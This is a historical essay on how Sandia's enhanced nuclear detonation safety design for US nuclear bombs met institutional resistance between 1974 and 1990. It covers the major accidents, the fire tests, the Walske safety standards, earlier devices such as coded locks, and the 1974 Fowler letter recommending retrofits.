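# Institutional resistance to enhanced nuclear detonation safety in the US stockpile, 1974–1990

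## The safety problem, the new design and the agencies that had to agree

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) is a design approach intended to leave a nuclear weapon unable to detonate after a fire, a crash or a lightning strike. Engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, developed it between 1968 and 1972, when no weapon in military hands had it. In November 1974 Sandia formally recommended that the government refit or retire older bombs and air-launched warheads. The last weapon on its list came off alert in 1990. Over those sixteen years, Sandia, the civilian agency that funded it and the armed services disagreed about cost, reliability, readiness for war and how dangerous the older weapons were.

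Much of the public record comes from a participant, Bill Stevens, who managed Sandia's nuclear safety department from its creation in 1968. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is detailed and candid, but it is written from Sandia's side. The National Security Archive (2022), a private research group that obtained the history under the Freedom of Information Act, values it highly but says a complete history would need more on the agencies' headquarters and the military commands.

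### Three accidents

Until the mid-1950s the United States kept a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule, which crews inserted only in preparation for war. The sealed-pit weapons that followed held the plutonium or uranium permanently inside a shell of high explosive. They made better use of scarce material and took less time to prepare. New batteries, inert until an electrical pulse activated them, could stay inside the weapon indefinitely. As Stevens points out, a weapon in storage now contained everything it needed to detonate. Its safety in peacetime depended largely on electrical switches.

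The main safety device was the ready/safe switch, also called the arm/safe switch. A small motor closed it when the aircraft supplied 28 volts of direct current. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Sandia engineer Weaver explains that a loose wire or short circuit in a damaged aircraft could supply the same voltage.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened. The breakup had pulled out that bomb's safing pins, and it went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, until the arm/safe switch, still at "safe", stopped the sequence. The other bomb fell without a parachute, did not get as far through the sequence, and broke apart when it hit the ground. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor who reviewed the case in 1969, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology,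 low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He added that inspectors had found such switches in the armed position on other flights, because of shorted wires or human error.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refueling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Another bomb fell into the sea, and searchers did not raise it until April. No nuclear explosion occurred because the explosive shell must fire evenly from many points at once to cause one, and an impact is likely to set it off at a single point. Designers call a weapon "one-point safe" if such an explosion gives almost no nuclear yield.

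Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and burned. The explosive in its four bombs detonated, again without a nuclear yield, and the cleanup of contaminated ice and debris took four months. All three bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based long-range missiles. SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, but it ended those flights the day after the Thule crash. Loaded aircraft continued to stand alert on the ground, ready to take off within minutes, which was known as quick reaction alert. In 1971 a Sandia committee that included Stevens named aircraft standing alert and the transport of weapons as the two most notable risks of plutonium contamination.

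No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear detonation. The official count is 32 accidents, and Weaver notes that this record made it easy to argue that existing practice was working. But even if all 32 had been fair tests of a sealed-pit weapon, which many were not, the record could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a chance of nuclear detonation as high as about 9 percent per accident.

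### What fire does to a circuit

Early confidence in the older weapons rested on assumptions about how they would fail. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, gives two examples. Soldered joints were expected to come open in an accident, and a short circuit to ground was expected to turn the weapon into a dud. On this view, fire damage would disarm the weapon, but nobody had tested the idea properly. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying nuclear bombs slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and burned. Stevens recalls no particular concern afterwards among Sandia's weapon developers about how their hardware behaved in such conditions.

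The testing began in 1969, in a division of his department under Stan Spray, the engineer who led the development of ENDS. Spray had reason to distrust circuit diagrams because he had been involved in an incident in which a test operator partly armed a live weapon by connecting cables in the wrong order.

For about two years Spray's division and Sandia's materials groups heated bare components, such as samples of the plastic coating on copper wire, and then circuit boards sealed in plastic, as in a real weapon. Plastic insulates well when cold, but when heated without oxygen it decomposes into char and its electrical resistance collapses irreversibly. By early 1972 the group had concluded that, within a certain range of temperature and time, short circuits between separate parts of a board were to be expected in every combination of board and sealing plastic it had tested. Weaver adds that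 boards could melt and short to other places, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. A soldered joint might well separate, as the designers had assumed, but the loose wire could then connect somewhere else.

One of the boards came from the W72, the warhead of a guided bomb called Walleye, which had just entered production. A heavy current through its ground circuit charred the plastic and splattered metal, creating electrical paths that were not in the design. The weapon had not yet been deployed, and Sandia's managers urged the civilian agency to stop production and recall the few finished units. Engineers quickly fitted fuses to prevent such currents.

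Stevens's staff could not solve the problem by calculation. They wrote a computer program to trace every way a circuit could fail dangerously and, to avoid secrecy rules, tried it on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove. Even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer, the preliminary runs indicated far more failure paths than anyone could examine, and real weapons were presumably at least as hard to analyze.

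### The Walske standards

By then the Defense Department had set new numerical limits on the risk. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Defense Department body that dealt with the civilian agency on nuclear weapons. In 1967 he began asking Sandia's engineers what the existing requirement meant. A typical version limited the probability of a premature detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and maintenance. It did not specify whether that limit applied per weapon, per type of weapon, per year, or to the whole stockpile.

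As Stevens reports it, Walske worked out one plausible reading. Take the limit as applying to each weapon, and assume a stockpile of 10,000:

10⁻⁶ per weapon × 10⁴ weapons = 10⁻², or one in 100.

A requirement that sounded extremely strict could thus permit a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere in the stockpile. (The product is actually the expected number of detonations, but at values this small it almost equals the chance of at least one.) Walske judged that no one in authority could accept such a figure. Sandia's designers had instead intended a one-in-a-million chance of detonation for each weapon involved in an accident.

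Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 separated the two cases. The limits apply to a bomb before it receives the signal that begins arming, and to a missile warhead before launch. They cover malfunctions of the weapon's own components, when the weapon is receiving no signals other than specified ones such as those for monitoring. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- in normal environments, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per weapon over its lifetime;
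- in abnormal environments, one in a million (10⁻⁶) per weapon exposure or accident.

Normal environments are those in which the weapon must survive and remain reliable, while abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, are those after which it is not expected to work fully. A separate letter the following month covered one-point safety, which requires that if the high explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

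For normal conditions, the same multiplication gives 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or a one in 100,000 chance for the stockpile over the weapons' lifetimes. If every weapon met the standard, 32 accidents involving one weapon each would add about three in 100,000.

Walske set the limits for future weapons, and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency of the time, that he understood they would add nothing to development times or costs. Weapons already deployed had been built to older specifications. A 1974 Sandia review found that the requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons were only one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. No one could measure whether a given weapon met the new limits. Spray's tests made it hard to claim that an older weapon did, but they did not show what its probability of accidental detonation was.

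This mattered because Stevens himself lists, among the field's principles, a working rule that nobody should spend scarce resources on making a weapon safer once it meets the agreed threshold. The rule is sensible, and it gave an official who believed the older weapons were good enough a respectable reason to leave them alone.

### Enhanced nuclear detonation safety

Stevens wanted a design whose safety did not depend on probability estimates. Part of the answer came from Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia manager who later became a vice president and pressed hardest for refitting old weapons. In the mid-1960s he had proposed safety switches that would respond only to a special signal, instead of to plain 28-volt current. Spray's division had the full concept by mid-1969 and briefed it to the Defense Department in late 1970. Later Sandia papers, including *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*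 (Wolfgang, 2012), describe the concept under three headings.

*Isolation* means that a barrier encloses the parts the weapon needs to detonate and keeps electrical energy away from them. Arming energy can enter only through a strong link, a rugged switch that stays open unless someone deliberately operates it.

*Incompatibility* means that the strong link closes only when it receives a unique signal, a pattern that a short circuit, a lightning strike or an aircraft's power supply is very unlikely to produce.

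*Inoperability.* A hot enough fire will eventually breach any barrier, so the designers make one of the parts needed for detonation a weak link, which fails permanently before the strong link does. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to fail long before the steel head around it.

The scheme is attractive because engineers do not have to predict which wires will touch in a particular crash, provided that the weak link always fails before the isolation does. That condition depends on only a few components, which engineers can test by burning and crushing them.

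One sincere objection was that a strong link is one more part that has to work in war, and if it sticks, the weapon is a dud. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem, because the weapon must always work when its owners want it to and never detonate otherwise. The services had raised the same complaint about earlier safety devices.

ENDS and insensitive high explosive (IHE) are separate safety features, and a weapon can have either one without the other. ENDS blocks the electrical route to a nuclear explosion, but it does not stop conventional explosive from going off in a crash. IHE is much harder to set off by fire or impact than conventional explosive, so it reduces the chance that an accident will scatter plutonium. Sandia designed ENDS for accidents like the one at Goldsboro. IHE might have prevented the contamination at Palomares.

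Los Alamos is one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts. Before IHE was available, it and Sandia had studied protecting conventional explosive with a hard case and thermal insulation. That would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not accept. In April 1972 a joint group from Sandia and Los Alamos recommended IHE for a planned high-yield bomb.

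### Who designed, paid for and held a weapon

Two 1953 documents divided the work between the AEC and the Defense Department. The AEC's laboratories designed the weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore were responsible for the nuclear parts, and Sandia for the electrical system that arms and fires them. Sandia nearly lost most of that role, and Stevens credits its president at the time, Donald Quarles, with saving it. Neither document dealt with safety, which seemed a wartime matter when weapons still had separate capsules. According to Stevens, both documents were still in force, essentially unchanged, when he wrote almost half a century later.

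The civilian agency also paid for the weapons. This agency was the AEC until 1975, then the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), and from 1977 the Department of Energy (DOE). The services specified what they wanted and took delivery. In effect they were ordering on another agency's budget, so a safety retrofit could easily look like money diverted from the next new weapon. The arrangement could still produce change quickly when the President wanted it. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, and the AEC received an additional $23 million for the work.

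The services did pay for part of a safety change, however, because they bought the aircraft equipment that sends arming signals to the bomb. A strong link is of little use if the aircraft cannot produce its unique signal, and the aging F-4 fighter could not send this signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground, as late as possible before takeoff. The Air Force chose instead to switch the strong link out of the circuit when crews loaded a new model of the B61 bomb, the B61-5, so the bombs stood alert without one of their two main safety features.

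Once a weapon was in military hands, its designers could not alter it on their own. To retrofit it with new safety parts, they needed the service to release the weapon and often to do the work. The Goldsboro accident in January 1961 had already shown the risk of relying on the services. Sandia had designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the accident, but the kits were still in the supply pipeline and the Air Force had not yet installed them. That type of bomb came off deployment until the work was complete. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that the services installed safety retrofits on time.

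Safety reviews gave the civilian side a small role. Under a 1960 Defense Department directive, each service convened groups to study its weapon systems and propose safety rules, which went to the President for approval. The AEC had one vote in these groups. Sandia sent a nonvoting technical adviser, who was often the only technically trained person in the room. Members who disagreed could attach a minority opinion. They submitted about fifty in the first fifteen years, more than 90 percent of them from the civilian member. Dissent sometimes led to changes. In a review of the Polaris submarine missile that began in 1970, AEC official Richard Shay held out alone over the risk that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

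The groups did not necessarily apply Walske's numbers. At a 1972 meeting in Walske's office, the chairman of the Army's safety committee said his group used only the directive's qualitative standards, and Stevens remembers that Walske grimaced. Those standards required measures to prevent a detonation but gave no probability.

Sandia could recommend a change to a weapon already on alert but could not order one. In 1974 it sent such a recommendation, signed by Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president.

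## Earlier safety devices and why the military distrusted them

When Sandia asked for changes to older weapons in 1974, the services had about fifteen years' experience with safety devices from the weapons laboratories. One of those devices had left many of the Navy's submarine warheads unlikely to detonate, so officers who resisted adding more hardware had sound engineering reasons.

One was reliability. A weapon with several safety devices works only if every one of them does. Suppose that a weapon is 95 percent reliable without them, and that designers add three which each work 99 times in 100:

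0.95 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.92.

Three good devices would cost about three weapons in every hundred, and a single bad one could cost far more.

The other concern was readiness. In the early 1950s crews had to charge a bomb's batteries before use, and the charge lasted less than a month. Stevens recalls that the services accepted this because they expected long warning of an attack. Missiles and quick reaction alert did not allow that much time. The Navy had long insisted that its nuclear weapons have a removable part, which the local commander would hold until the weapon was needed, but the time needed to put it back became unacceptable for submarine missiles.

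### Switches that sensed flight

In 1955 Don Cotter, a Sandia engineer who later held a senior Pentagon post, argued for a bomb switch that would close only when the bomb was moving as it would in a real attack. The idea reached missile warheads in 1958 with the W49, which armed the first American long-range missiles. Peurifoy, who led the design of its electrical system, had left out the usual arm/safe switch. He reasoned that the warhead was inert until the missile sent it two separate 28-volt signals, which it would do only after launch.

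An Air Force safety group that reviewed the design in January 1958 wrote that anyone who knew the circuits, and had a little equipment and time, could detonate this warhead or any other the group had studied. The group proposed relying on guards, but Peurifoy wanted to change the hardware. He had Stevens, then a new engineer working under him, put two prototype sensing switches into the arming circuit.

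These were the first environmental sensing devices for warheads. Each contained a switch that stayed open until sustained acceleration moved a mechanism inside the device. While the switch was open, electricity that reached the warhead's connector could not pass through that line to the parts that fire the detonators. The designers had a fairly mundane danger in mind. John Foster, a leading Livermore physicist, had watched a technician at a military site probe a warhead's connector with a meter, apparently to run an unauthorized test.

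The Army objected on technical grounds. Its engineers at Picatinny Arsenal designed the equipment that connected a warhead to an Army missile and signaled the warhead when to arm. Sandia originally planned for its switches to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. Captain Samuel Skemp, the Army's project officer for the Jupiter missile, said that they might interfere with Picatinny's equipment at the most critical moment of the flight. Peurifoy's group changed the switches to close during launch instead. It also renamed them from "trajectory sensing" to "environmental sensing" devices, because the old name suggested arming, which was Picatinny's responsibility. Even so, according to Stevens, the Army never accepted the need for them. The Air Force accepted it after its safety group endorsed the idea.

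In 1959 Sandia began a multimillion-dollar program to fit safety devices to all the warheads bound for Europe. Military crews would use kits to modify those already in the stockpile. Most of the devices would use the same miniature switch, which contained a piston that metered the flow of air in a cylinder. Manufacturers had to hold the piston's diameter to within 20 millionths of an inch. Using a common part saved money, but a hidden flaw in it would have affected much of the stockpile. Stevens calls the choice "decidedly risky", mainly because commercial suppliers might not have been able to make the switch. One supplier's method of coating the moving parts to control friction saved the effort.

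Sandia's staff called the devices "goofproofers" because they guarded against mistakes by the people who handled warheads. Air Force officers took this as an insult and, according to the National Security Archive, told a Sandia manager that the service had no "goof-off" personnel. The label was especially tactless because the Air Force regarded disciplined crews as its own contribution to safety. In the early safety reviews, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings had argued that hardware alone could never make weapons safe enough. His thinking led to screening for people in critical jobs and to the rule that nobody should work on a nuclear weapon alone.

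Sandia's own project groups also disliked the program. They resented an order from above about what went inside their warheads, and some of their leaders did not look forward to explaining to military customers why a finished design needed a safety correction.

### Coded locks

A sensing device does not work in a demolition charge, because soldiers put the charge in place by hand and it never flies. For these weapons Don Wilkes, another Sandia engineer, invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and returned worried about how firmly the United States controlled the nuclear weapons assigned to allied forces. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, who had traveled with them as scientific adviser, saw that Wilkes's switch could serve as a lock.

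Sandia called the lock a "prescribed action link", but the services insisted on "permissive action link", or PAL, and that name stuck. In 1961 and 1962, three high-level committees studied whether the lock was needed, and some of the studies favored relying on guards and procedures alone. Jack Howard, a Sandia executive who demonstrated a prototype, recalled that the military called it "an interesting solution" but said they had no problem for it to solve.

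The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected more generally that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." The journalist Eric Schlosser, who interviewed both Stevens and Peurifoy, quotes the statement in *Command and Control* (2013). Before a crew can use a locked weapon, someone with authority has to release the code, the code has to reach the unit, and the crew has to enter it correctly with equipment that works. A failure at any step leaves the weapon useless. This mattered more because President Eisenhower had agreed in December 1959 that senior commanders could use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, and a lock whose code had to come from Washington could prevent them from doing so.

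Problems with the first locks gave the critics more to complain about. The AEC delivered kits to Air Force units in Europe only about seven months after it got the money. Crews on the ground opened the locks with a battery-powered electronic controller, but the batteries and their chargers proved unreliable. Schlosser writes that the batteries tended to run down without warning, leaving crews unable to unlock their weapons. Sandia sent Gene Ives and Ken Flynn to Europe to work with the crews and report faults to the designers, which, Stevens says, calmed some of the anger. But some officers had concluded that civilians had forced equipment on them that was bad enough to endanger their missions. Stevens recalled military men, some of them retired, berating him over it.

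SAC resisted coded locks longest. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO roles but not SAC's bombers at American bases. SAC refused the locks for its own bombs, and its bombers did not receive them until many years later. It did accept other new controls. In 1959 it began to install a second arming switch in its cockpits, known as the War-Peace Switch, so that one crew member could no longer release a nuclear bomb alone. It also accepted an improved version of the main arming control. A bomber's crew could operate both without help from anyone outside the aircraft, so SAC's main objection to coded locks seems to have been that a crew would have to wait for a code.

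### The Polaris warhead

The W47 warhead gave the military its strongest reason to distrust safety devices. Livermore designed it for the first Polaris missiles, which went to sea in 1960, and gave it a mechanical safing device. Inert material filled the space inside the pit, the weapon's core of nuclear material. If the high explosive went off by accident, the filler would keep the core from being squeezed enough to cause a nuclear explosion. A motor would pull the filler out when the warhead armed, but if the motor stuck, the warhead would be a dud.

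Stevens describes a Livermore warhead for the Navy that failed in this way. He does not name it, but the laboratory, the customer and the mechanism all fit the W47. A Livermore physicist had designed the mechanism in a hurry, and Sandia's branch at Livermore arranged for its production. During development, engineers tested it in ordinary air. In the finished weapon it sat in an atmosphere without oxygen, which increased the friction between its metal surfaces so much that its spring-wound motor could not turn it. Engineers discovered the fault only when they tested weapons from the stockpile. An electric motor would have needed more power than the missile provided, and Sandia's engineers had failed to get the Navy to supply it.

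Schlosser writes that perhaps 75 percent or more of the W47s would not have detonated, and quotes an assessment of "almost zero confidence that the warhead would work as intended." By his account, Livermore tried for four years to repair the mechanism and failed, and the Navy then had to replace every warhead. The replacements had a different fission stage, code-named Kinglet, which did not need a moving part to be one-point safe. By other accounts, only the higher-yield version of the W47 received it. The 75 percent figure is less certain than the failure itself. Stevens does not say how many warheads were duds, but he confirms that the repair was costly and says that the Navy "did not soon forgive the errors."

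The failure also made people inside the laboratories more cautious. In March 1967 Howard wrote to Edward Teller, then an associate director at Livermore, about a colleague's proposal for a new use of mechanical safing. In the letter, which Stevens reprints, he warned that the proposal's audience would be pained by the "reliability price" of the existing systems. Howard favored more research and thought that a further large gain in safety might be practical. But he wrote that designers had already put so many safety parts in series that the next one might do more harm than good. For example, he wrote, the wires that ran into a warhead to operate its coded lock might also let in lightning, which could cause a full nuclear explosion. He suggested fitting some protection to a weapon's shipping container instead, so that a missile in its silo would not carry the extra weight or the risk of failure.

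Howard was no opponent of safety work. The following year he set up the department under Stevens that developed ENDS.

### Which failures counted against ENDS

The W47's device was meant to limit the effect of an accidental explosion, whereas ENDS addressed an electrical danger. A laboratory had chosen a weak motor and tested it in the wrong atmosphere, mistakes that could be avoided with a strong link. But a strong link also has parts that must move after years inside a closed weapon, so the W47 was a fair reason to demand long tests under realistic storage conditions before fitting strong links to thousands of bombs. The W47 also showed that a safety device can fail because the laboratory and the service have not agreed on what the missile or aircraft will supply. ENDS could fail the same way, since it needed new aircraft equipment to send the unique signal.

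The military's complaints about coded locks applied less to ENDS. The batteries that ran down were in the locks' controller, which ENDS did not need. SAC's worry about waiting for a code did not apply either, because a unique signal is a fixed pattern that the aircraft can produce without anyone's permission. Stevens explains that both devices are open switches in the arming circuit, but the lock should close as soon as an authorized order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, while the safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has committed the weapon to its target. Sandia kept the two kinds of hardware separate for this reason. Officers who had dealt with dead PAL batteries could understandably have seen little difference between them, since both were coded switches from Sandia.

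Environmental sensing devices were a more encouraging precedent. They required no action from the crew because the launch itself closed the switch, and Sandia had answered the Army's technical objection by turning the devices around. Their safety weakness was that an accident can resemble flight, as it did at Goldsboro. The unique signal was meant to correct this, so the experience with sensing devices supported the case for ENDS.

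The Joint Chiefs' statement is less convincing than the reliability objection. Even if no device can increase both safety and readiness, a device can increase one without reducing the other, as the sensing switches nearly did. Unsafe weapons also reduce readiness. In 1962 Sandia searched the stockpile for parts that a ship's radio or radar might set off by accident. It found one in the B27 bomb, where a small explosive switch was the main safety device between the high-voltage batteries and the firing circuit. The bombs went into storage, unavailable for use, until engineers could replace the switch with an electrical relay. The case also supports Howard's warning, because the dangerous part was a safety device.

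Howard's idea of putting the protection on the container would have done little for bombers on alert, because their bombs were already out of their containers and loaded on the aircraft. To work in a fire or crash, the protection had to be inside the bomb. But a strong link might no longer close after ten or fifteen years. The W47's fault had appeared only in tests of weapons from the stockpile, and in 1974 the stockpile had no weapons with ENDS for Sandia to test.

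## The Fowler letter of 1974

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, reporting to Fowler. He read the reports of past nuclear weapon accidents, many of which he had never had access to before, and later said that they "scared the hell out of me." By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of Spray's tests and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft needed attention first.

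Fowler explained that choice in his letter, and a copy survives in an appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). Aircraft had a history of accidents with nuclear weapons on board, and the ready/safe switches in aircraft weapons often operated when they should not have. Charlie Burks, the Sandia manager who drafted the letter, later put the number of such switch incidents at "thirty-some".

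According to Schlosser, Peurifoy held that Sandia could no longer presume the weapons were safe. He proposed fitting ENDS to four older bomb types that were at risk of accidents in everyday service: the B28FI, the B43, the B57 and the B61-1. Fowler agreed and arranged for Small Staff, Sandia's top management council, to hear the proposal.

### The briefing of 1 February 1974

W. Ray Reynolds gave the briefing. According to Stevens, the managers' reactions reportedly ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Tom Cook, vice president in charge of Sandia's Livermore branch, and Al Narath, vice president for research, led the opposition, which prevailed. They argued that a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would use resources better spent on research.

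Jack Howard, by then executive vice president, apparently took no side. This puzzled Stevens, because Howard had set up the safety department. Stevens attributes Howard's neutrality to his having played no part in developing this proposal. Howard may also have still believed, as he had warned in 1967, that one more safety part might do more harm than good.

Stevens and Schlosser are the main sources for the meeting, and both sympathize with the retrofit. Stevens's use of "reportedly" suggests that he was relying on what others told him. Narath, at least, did not remain hostile. In a 2013 letter to Schlosser, he recalled unsuccessfully supporting Peurifoy for a national security award in the 1990s and remarked that Peurifoy's commitment to safety "had not made him many friends" among weapon physicists.

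The worry about Sandia's reputation was partly justified. The services relied on Sandia's word that a weapon would work, and the failure of the Polaris warhead had shown how long a customer could hold a grudge. Sandia had admitted a fault in the W72 two years earlier, but that weapon had not yet been deployed. It would be harder to tell SAC that bombs already loaded on its aircraft might not be safe in a fire.

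Even so, Sandia could describe the problem without admitting to careless work, because the older weapons had been built for less demanding conditions. For some of them, fire was the only accident condition in the written requirements. Fowler made this argument in November. It was accurate but incomplete, since Spray's tests had also shown that Sandia's engineers were wrong about how heat affects a circuit. Any embarrassment to Sandia was not evidence of how dangerous the weapons were.

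The prospect of replacing older bombs gave Cook and Narath a better argument. Refitting a bomb due to retire in a few years would have wasted money, and a new bomb could bring military improvements as well as safer circuits. Sandia and Los Alamos were already working on new bombs with strong links, including the B61-3 and B61-4. Later that February, Fowler and a Los Alamos official sent the AEC a study of safety features for those two models.

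Replacing the old weapons would take years. By the dates in Fowler's letter, the B61 and the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by bombers, had each taken about five years from the start of development to reach the stockpile. A policy paper of 24 April 1975, reprinted in the same appendix, gave 1980 as the earliest date for any newly started weapon. New weapons were also not necessarily safer. The W69, which had entered the stockpile in 1972, four years after Walske set his standards, and the B61-2, which was only just entering it in 1974, both lacked ENDS. New weapons would solve the problem only if they included the safety parts, arrived on time and actually replaced the old ones.

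The managers were probably right about the immediate effect on the budget. Each retrofit would need designers, tests and factory time. Unlike Kennedy's coded locks, this retrofit came with no presidential order and no extra money, so it would have competed with everything else in the budget. Sandia was also moving people into new work. In March 1974 it set up a directorate for nuclear power and for the security of nuclear transport and storage sites, largely by transferring staff from a department that had grown up under Peurifoy. He had recommended these new missions in a 1973 study for Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks.

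But that showed only that the retrofit had a cost. To decide whether it was worthwhile, the managers needed an estimate of the danger, and Stevens does not report that anyone offered one. Opponents could fairly have pointed out that the military had not had an officially listed nuclear weapon accident since 1968, and that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air. Both facts made an accident less likely, but they did not reduce the chance that a weapon would detonate in one.

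Schlosser also reports the argument that weapon safety was ultimately the Defense Department's responsibility and that Sandia could not give the services orders. This was correct, but it was a poor reason for Sandia to stay silent, because Sandia had the test results and the department could not act on a problem nobody had told it about.

Peurifoy later wrote that his major disagreements over weapon safety had been with Sandia's senior management and the civilian agencies, more than with the military. The February meeting was an early example, because Sandia's management had turned the proposal down before any general heard it.

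### General Graves

In April 1974 Fowler and Peurifoy took the briefing to Washington. They presented it to Major General Ernest Graves, an Army officer who ran the AEC's Division of Military Application, which oversaw Sandia's weapons work. By this time they had added IHE to the proposed retrofit.

Stevens calls Graves and his staff "passive recipients", and Schlosser writes that Graves did nothing. Fowler's letter adds a little to these accounts. On 12 September Graves wrote to Fowler about requirements for future weapons, suggesting that the weapons be required to stay safe even when stray electrical signals reached them. When the two men talked in early November, Graves pointed out that any plan to make the aircraft weapons safer belonged in a larger plan for modernizing and retiring the stockpile.

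Graves therefore seems to have accepted the principle for new weapons but left older ones to a wider program. This was reasonable for an official responsible for the whole stockpile, because safety changes would compete with new production for the same factories. It also meant that fixing a safety problem in a bomb on alert would have to wait until the AEC and the services had agreed on many other things.

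Fowler and Peurifoy decided to formally record their concerns. Burks managed the B61 program, so he knew both the old and new designs. Fowler signed the letter on 15 November 1974 and addressed it to Graves.

### What Fowler wrote

Fowler began by explaining that designers had expected most aircraft weapons to spend long periods in igloos (earth-covered storage bunkers) and little time in transport, but in the early 1960s the services began keeping many of them on alert, on the ground and in the air. Requirements for new weapons had slowly come to reflect this change since 1968. Fowler also reminded Graves that the AEC had itself commissioned a study of safety on aircraft, which Sandia completed in 1971.

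Fowler found that all the existing weapons, including the B61-2, fell short of then-current standards for abnormal environments. Their safety devices could not be relied on to stay predictably safe in an accident. He cited charred plastic, melted solder and stray voltage as possible causes of failure. Each bomb did contain a switch that sensed some condition of its release or fall, which Fowler acknowledged would help.

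Fowler also acknowledged that the replacements, the B61-3, the B61-4 and the planned B77 bomb, would meet the new requirements only while a control that could override the unique signal stayed in its normal position.

Fowler proposed retiring some weapons or refitting them with two independent safety devices based on strong and weak links, and replacing the rest with newer bombs.

| Weapon | Use | Proposed action |
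|---|---|---|
| W25 | Genie air-to-air rocket | Retire or retrofit |
| W28 | Hound Dog air-launched missile | Retire or retrofit |
| W69 | Short-range attack missile (SRAM) | Retire or retrofit |
| W72 | Walleye guided bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B53 | Nine-megaton bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B57, antisubmarine version | Depth bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B61-0, B61-1, B61-2 | Bombs for fighters and bombers | Retire or retrofit |
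| B28EX, B28RE | Bombs carried outside the aircraft | Replace with B61-3, -4, -5 and B77 |
| B28FI | Bomb carried inside bombers | Replace with B77 |
| B43 | Bomb for fighters and bombers | Replace with B61-3, -4, -5 and B77 |
| B57, tactical version | Bomb for use against land targets | Replace with a planned new bomb, a NATO bomb, or both |

The declassified copy sets no separate date for any weapon. Fowler wrote only that these steps could greatly improve safety "over the next decade", which Stevens takes to mean 1975 to 1985. Schlosser writes that Fowler wanted the weapons on the first list retired or refitted immediately, which makes the program sound more abrupt than it was.

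In February, Fowler and Peurifoy had wanted to refit the B28FI, the B43 and the B57. Their list now left the B28FI, the B43 and the tactical B57 as they were until new bombs arrived, much as Cook and Narath had argued. This made the proposal cheaper, but the B28 was SAC's most widely deployed bomb, and its safety on alert would now depend on how soon the B77 was ready.

Stevens reports that, for the years in between, Fowler recommended that the Secretary of Defense be told of the risks of keeping these weapons on quick reaction alert, and that the AEC recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons."

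This was the only part of the letter that could have reduced the danger within weeks, and it needed no new hardware. It was also the part most likely to anger the military. SAC kept loaded bombers on alert so that they could take off before a surprise attack destroyed them, and a laboratory that designed electrical parts wanted the AEC to advise the Pentagon on which of those bombers were needed. However, Fowler left the judgment to others, and SAC could have answered that every aircraft on alert was absolutely required.

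The April 1975 policy paper responded to the concern about readiness. It noted that the United States had given up airborne alert because of the accidents at Palomares and Thule, and asked readers to imagine what an accident with a nuclear yield would do to the alert force. On this reasoning, flying fewer of the older weapons for a few years might preserve more readiness than it sacrificed, though that depended on how likely such an accident was.

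Fowler could say that the safety devices might fail, but he gave no figure for how often and could not have, because no test could reproduce every crash. Stevens later wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, that the risks of accidental detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known." An official with a fixed budget therefore knew the cost of improvements but not the size of the danger, and could ask for more study without appearing unreasonable.

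### Why a letter mattered more than a briefing

Sandia's managers had heard the main facts in February, and Graves in April. But listeners could later remember a briefing as one contractor's opinion or an idea still under discussion, and after an accident, investigators would have had trouble proving what anyone had been told. The letter had a registry number, and the distribution list in the copy reprinted by Sandia National Laboratories assigns the first twelve copies to named recipients, including Graves, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the AEC's Albuquerque office, Sparks and Cook. Seven more copies went to others, including Peurifoy and Stevens.

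The letter also made it harder to do nothing. An official who has only been briefed can wait for somebody else to act. But the laboratory that had designed the weapons' electrical systems had now sent Graves a formal recommendation, which included informing the Secretary of Defense. If Graves did not pass the warning on, that would be his own decision, and the letter would be evidence of it. Peurifoy later wrote that "fireworks erupted in Washington" because the letter had destroyed plausible deniability.

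Because the letter was secret, officials could still deny to anyone without the right clearances that they had been warned. The distribution list included nobody in Congress, so no outsider could ask what had become of the recommendations. A written warning could protect Fowler and expose Graves to blame after a disaster, but until then it put pressure on officials only if somebody above them read it and wanted an answer.

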